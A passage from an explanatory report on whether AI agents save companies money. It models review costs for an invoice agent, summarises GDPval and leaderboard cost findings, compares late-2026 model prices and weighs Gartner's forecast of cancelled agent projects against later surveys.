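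Reviewing 30% is the cheapest of these options only if an error costs between about $24 and $130. Below that range, the company should let the agent work alone, and above it, clerks should check everything. Many companies probably don't know what their errors cost to within a factor of five. Estimating that cost could save the manufacturer more than negotiating a lower token price. It can start by adding up the refunds, disputes and staff time from last year's wrong payments.

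### More workflows

An agent for a new workflow can reuse some of the first agent's software:

| Shared between workflows | Needed again for each workflow |
|---|---|
| The harness and its logs | Rules from the people who know the work |
| Connections to common systems | Connections to specialised systems |
| The code that blocks or delays actions | The conditions that this code enforces |
| The review screen and queue | Test cases, thresholds, audits and planted errors |

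Keeping the rules current, auditing accepted invoices and planting errors cost about $2,200 a month in the earlier examples, not counting engineering. When the company changes the model, it has to retest every workflow.

Suppose $10,000 of the monthly $25,000 pays for shared parts and $15,000 recurs for each workflow. If the company has 10,000 cases in all and each costs the same as an invoice, dividing them among several workflows has this effect:

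| Workflows | Cases in each | Building and upkeep | Saving against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $25,000 | $38,000 |
| 3 | 3,333 | $55,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | $70,000 | −$7,000 |

Once the shared parts are built, another workflow breaks even at about 2,400 cases a month, compared with 4,000 for the first. A company with dozens of small processes may find that only a few are worth automating this way.

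### A better agent

If the agent makes half as many errors, the $57,000 falls to $38,500. The clerks still review 3,000 invoices for $15,000, so review rises from 26% of the cost to 39%. The company can avoid this by reviewing fewer invoices. In the next table, the riskiest 15% of invoices hold half the errors, and the riskiest 30% still hold 70%:

| Agent's errors a month | 30% review | 15% review | No review |
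|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $57,000 | $67,500 | $105,000 |
| 500 | $38,500 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| 250 | $29,250 | $26,250 | $30,000 |
| 100 | $23,700 | $18,000 | $15,000 |

The third row shows the earlier design, in which software takes over fifteen of the twenty steps. Together with a lower review rate, this change would save about $30,000 a month, more than the entire cost of building and upkeep. The actual saving would probably be smaller because the remaining steps are the difficult ones.

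In the last row, routine review costs more than it saves, so the company would need only its random audits, which would cost about $1,500 a month.

### How review changed the savings in GDPval

The best published figures for testing this model come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave models 220 tasks based on real professional work, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and reports. Experts from the same occupation then compared the results with a professional's version without being told which was which.

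A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task, which cost $361 at median wages. Assessing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The researchers calculated the cost of trying the model once, reviewing the result and having a person do the whole task if the result wasn't good enough:

model cost + review cost + (1 − win rate) × cost of a person doing the task

The win rate is how often experts preferred the model's version. The researchers also estimated the cost of letting the model try repeatedly, with a review after each attempt. The table shows how many times cheaper each approach was than an unaided professional:

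| Model | Win rate | No review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional before the researchers counted review and rework, but only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper afterward. With those costs included, GPT-4o was more expensive than doing the work by hand. Under the formula, trying a model once saves money only if its win rate is above roughly 24%, which is the cost of review divided by the cost of doing the work by hand.

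These models are old, and newer ones should win more often. But even a model that always won would cut the cost only to about a quarter of a professional's, because every result would still need an $86 review. To save more, a company would have to review faster or review fewer results, as in the invoice example.

The estimate may overstate the cost of using the models. A result can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing results, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they considered about 29% bad or catastrophic. If a person had to redo only those, GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper by the same formula. The reviewers were also comparing several versions of the work, which may take longer than checking one.

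Other assumptions favour the models. The researchers assumed that review would catch every unsatisfactory result, and they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its results. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. If reviewers caught four out of five catastrophic results, that saving would disappear if each one they missed cost more than about $15,000.

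The tasks also came with complete instructions and didn't require proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length. A company would have to pay someone to find and write down the missing information.

GDPval measured review time but not rework, because the researchers assumed that a person would redo a failed task from scratch. A later version, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, but the score doesn't measure how many hours a company's staff would spend correcting the model's work.

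An agent may save money only if staff can correct its work instead of redoing it. The best model in Hong's test earned 82% of the marks but never met Epoch's standard. Using such an agent might save Epoch's staff most of a day if they could fix its work quickly, but it would add to their costs if they reviewed the work and then started again.

Review can also take longer than the six minutes assumed for an invoice. If each review took 10.8 minutes and cost $9, as in the earlier study of silent programming errors, the $57,000 arrangement would cost $69,000, and the break-even point would rise to about 4,900 invoices a month.

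### Paying for a better agent

With 30% review, each percentage point of accuracy the invoice agent gains prevents 37 undetected errors a month. That is worth $3,700, or 37 cents per invoice, which limits what the company should pay for a better model.

Published tests suggest that spending more on a model often doesn't improve accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper model was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. In 21 of 36 comparisons, having a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy.

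The harness also affected the price. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. For the invoice agent, two points would be worth 74 cents per invoice, while a ninefold increase in its model cost would add $4.

With the same models, harnesses built for a particular task were more accurate than a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on fixing software. The general harness was cheaper to run in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so a company may pay more for model use as well as engineering to get the extra accuracy.

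Small tests make these choices uncertain. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's records and compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. On 48 software repair tasks, the best agent cost $170.78. Another agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

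The agent that scored higher can still be the better choice for the company when failures are expensive and the model is cheap, even without firm evidence that it is more accurate. The gap is seven tasks, so if it is real, the better agent costs about $20 for each additional repair, which is less than half an hour of a person's time at the illustrative $50 an hour. More test cases would make the choice easier. On a programming benchmark with 307 tasks, all four steps along the frontier were statistically significant.

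Companies should also check reported costs. One run had a published cost of $489.29, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from its token records. The figures differed because of how cached text was handled. They also found that testing mainly on medium-difficulty tasks could understate the cost of the full software benchmark by 20.4%. An invoice trial that left out difficult cases could also understate the cost. None of the costs Srinivasan and Menzies report include human review.

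A company can choose an agent without testing every candidate in full. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated giving all the agents a small equal budget, dropping the worse half and repeating this with the rest. On the software tasks, this cost 6.6% as much as testing everything and usually found an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The saving was smaller when they didn't assume that the cost of each task was known in advance.

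### What models cost in late 2026

OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens for Astra and $0.10 for Sol (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*). Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as Astra, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

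Suppose the invoice agent reads 480,000 tokens over its 20 steps, as before, and writes 10,000. At OpenAI's prices, and ignoring any charge for storing text in the cache, an invoice would cost:

| | Reading without caching | Reading with caching | Writing | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.84 | $0.52 | $0.40 | $0.92 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.96 | $0.13 | $0.10 | $0.23 |

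The assumed $0.50 falls between these two totals. Astra costs $0.69 more per invoice than Sol, so it is worth choosing if its accuracy is at least two percentage points higher. Without caching, the difference is $3.18, and Astra would have to be almost nine points more accurate.

This comparison assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, but they often don't. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it used only a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task was about the same, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the company's broader index, the higher price outweighed the saving in tokens.

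*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on that index. OpenAI says that Astra beat Fable on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, although the two models have the same token prices. OpenAI is a vendor comparing itself with a competitor, but the result shows why the manufacturer should measure cost per correct invoice. Processing an invoice is much simpler than most of the index's tasks, but if the agent cost $26.54 per invoice, a clerk would be cheaper even if the agent never made a mistake.

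The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. But Sol scored three points lower on coding than its own predecessor, partly because it omitted key facts more often when answering questions. The manufacturer would need to rerun its tests even before switching to a newer version of the same model.

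For the invoice agent, cheaper tokens save little, since model use is only $5,000 of the $57,000. They could be more valuable if the company used them to improve accuracy, for example by having the agent search more contracts. On long cases, where the model bill can exceed the cost of review, lower prices save much more.

### Gartner's forecast and what has happened since

In June 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most projects at the time were early experiments driven by hype.

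The forecast period doesn't end for another year, and later surveys don't test the forecast directly. Hale (2026) reports in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This is consistent with one of Gartner's reasons, but the figure covers all kinds of AI projects and is a share of firms, not projects. A firm that abandoned one of its twenty projects would count the same as one that abandoned them all.

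Other surveys measure disappointment, which may not lead to cancellation. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using agents said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. A year later, a Gartner report found that only 3% of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals for AI (Moore, 2026).

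Other evidence is more positive. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) cites an index from the consulting firm BCG in which nearly half of companies get meaningful value from AI, up from about 5% in 2025. It also reports that Gartner expects spending on agents to rise by 139% in 2026, to $206.5 billion. Higher spending doesn't refute the forecast, because companies can cancel many projects while spending more on the ones that work.

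BCG's "nearly half" and Gartner's 3% could both be accurate, because a company can get value from AI and still miss its savings target. According to Blake, the gains in BCG's index were concentrated in narrow uses that companies monitored well. A plausible reason, based on the invoice model, is that a narrow, high-volume workflow spreads its fixed costs over many cases, and monitoring helps the company decide which cases to review.

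All these figures are companies' own judgements, and the surveys used different questions and samples. Measured returns from named businesses would be better evidence, but the accounts described earlier contain few. Neither Salesforce nor Zup, for example, published the error rates and review costs needed to calculate a return.

Anthropic's office shop comes closer to a measured outcome, since it mostly stopped losing money in its second phase. But the experiment was small, its customers were Anthropic's own staff, and breaking even on sales doesn't cover the engineers' time. Epoch partly automated its chart-making, which is a more ordinary success, though Hong and colleagues found that work on other tasks still needed substantial revision.

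Many companies may not have the records to work out their own return. In a Gartner survey, about 11% of organisations didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Besides its spending, the manufacturer would need to record each month how many hours clerks spend on review and correction, how many wrong payments its audits find, and how much time engineers spend on the agent.
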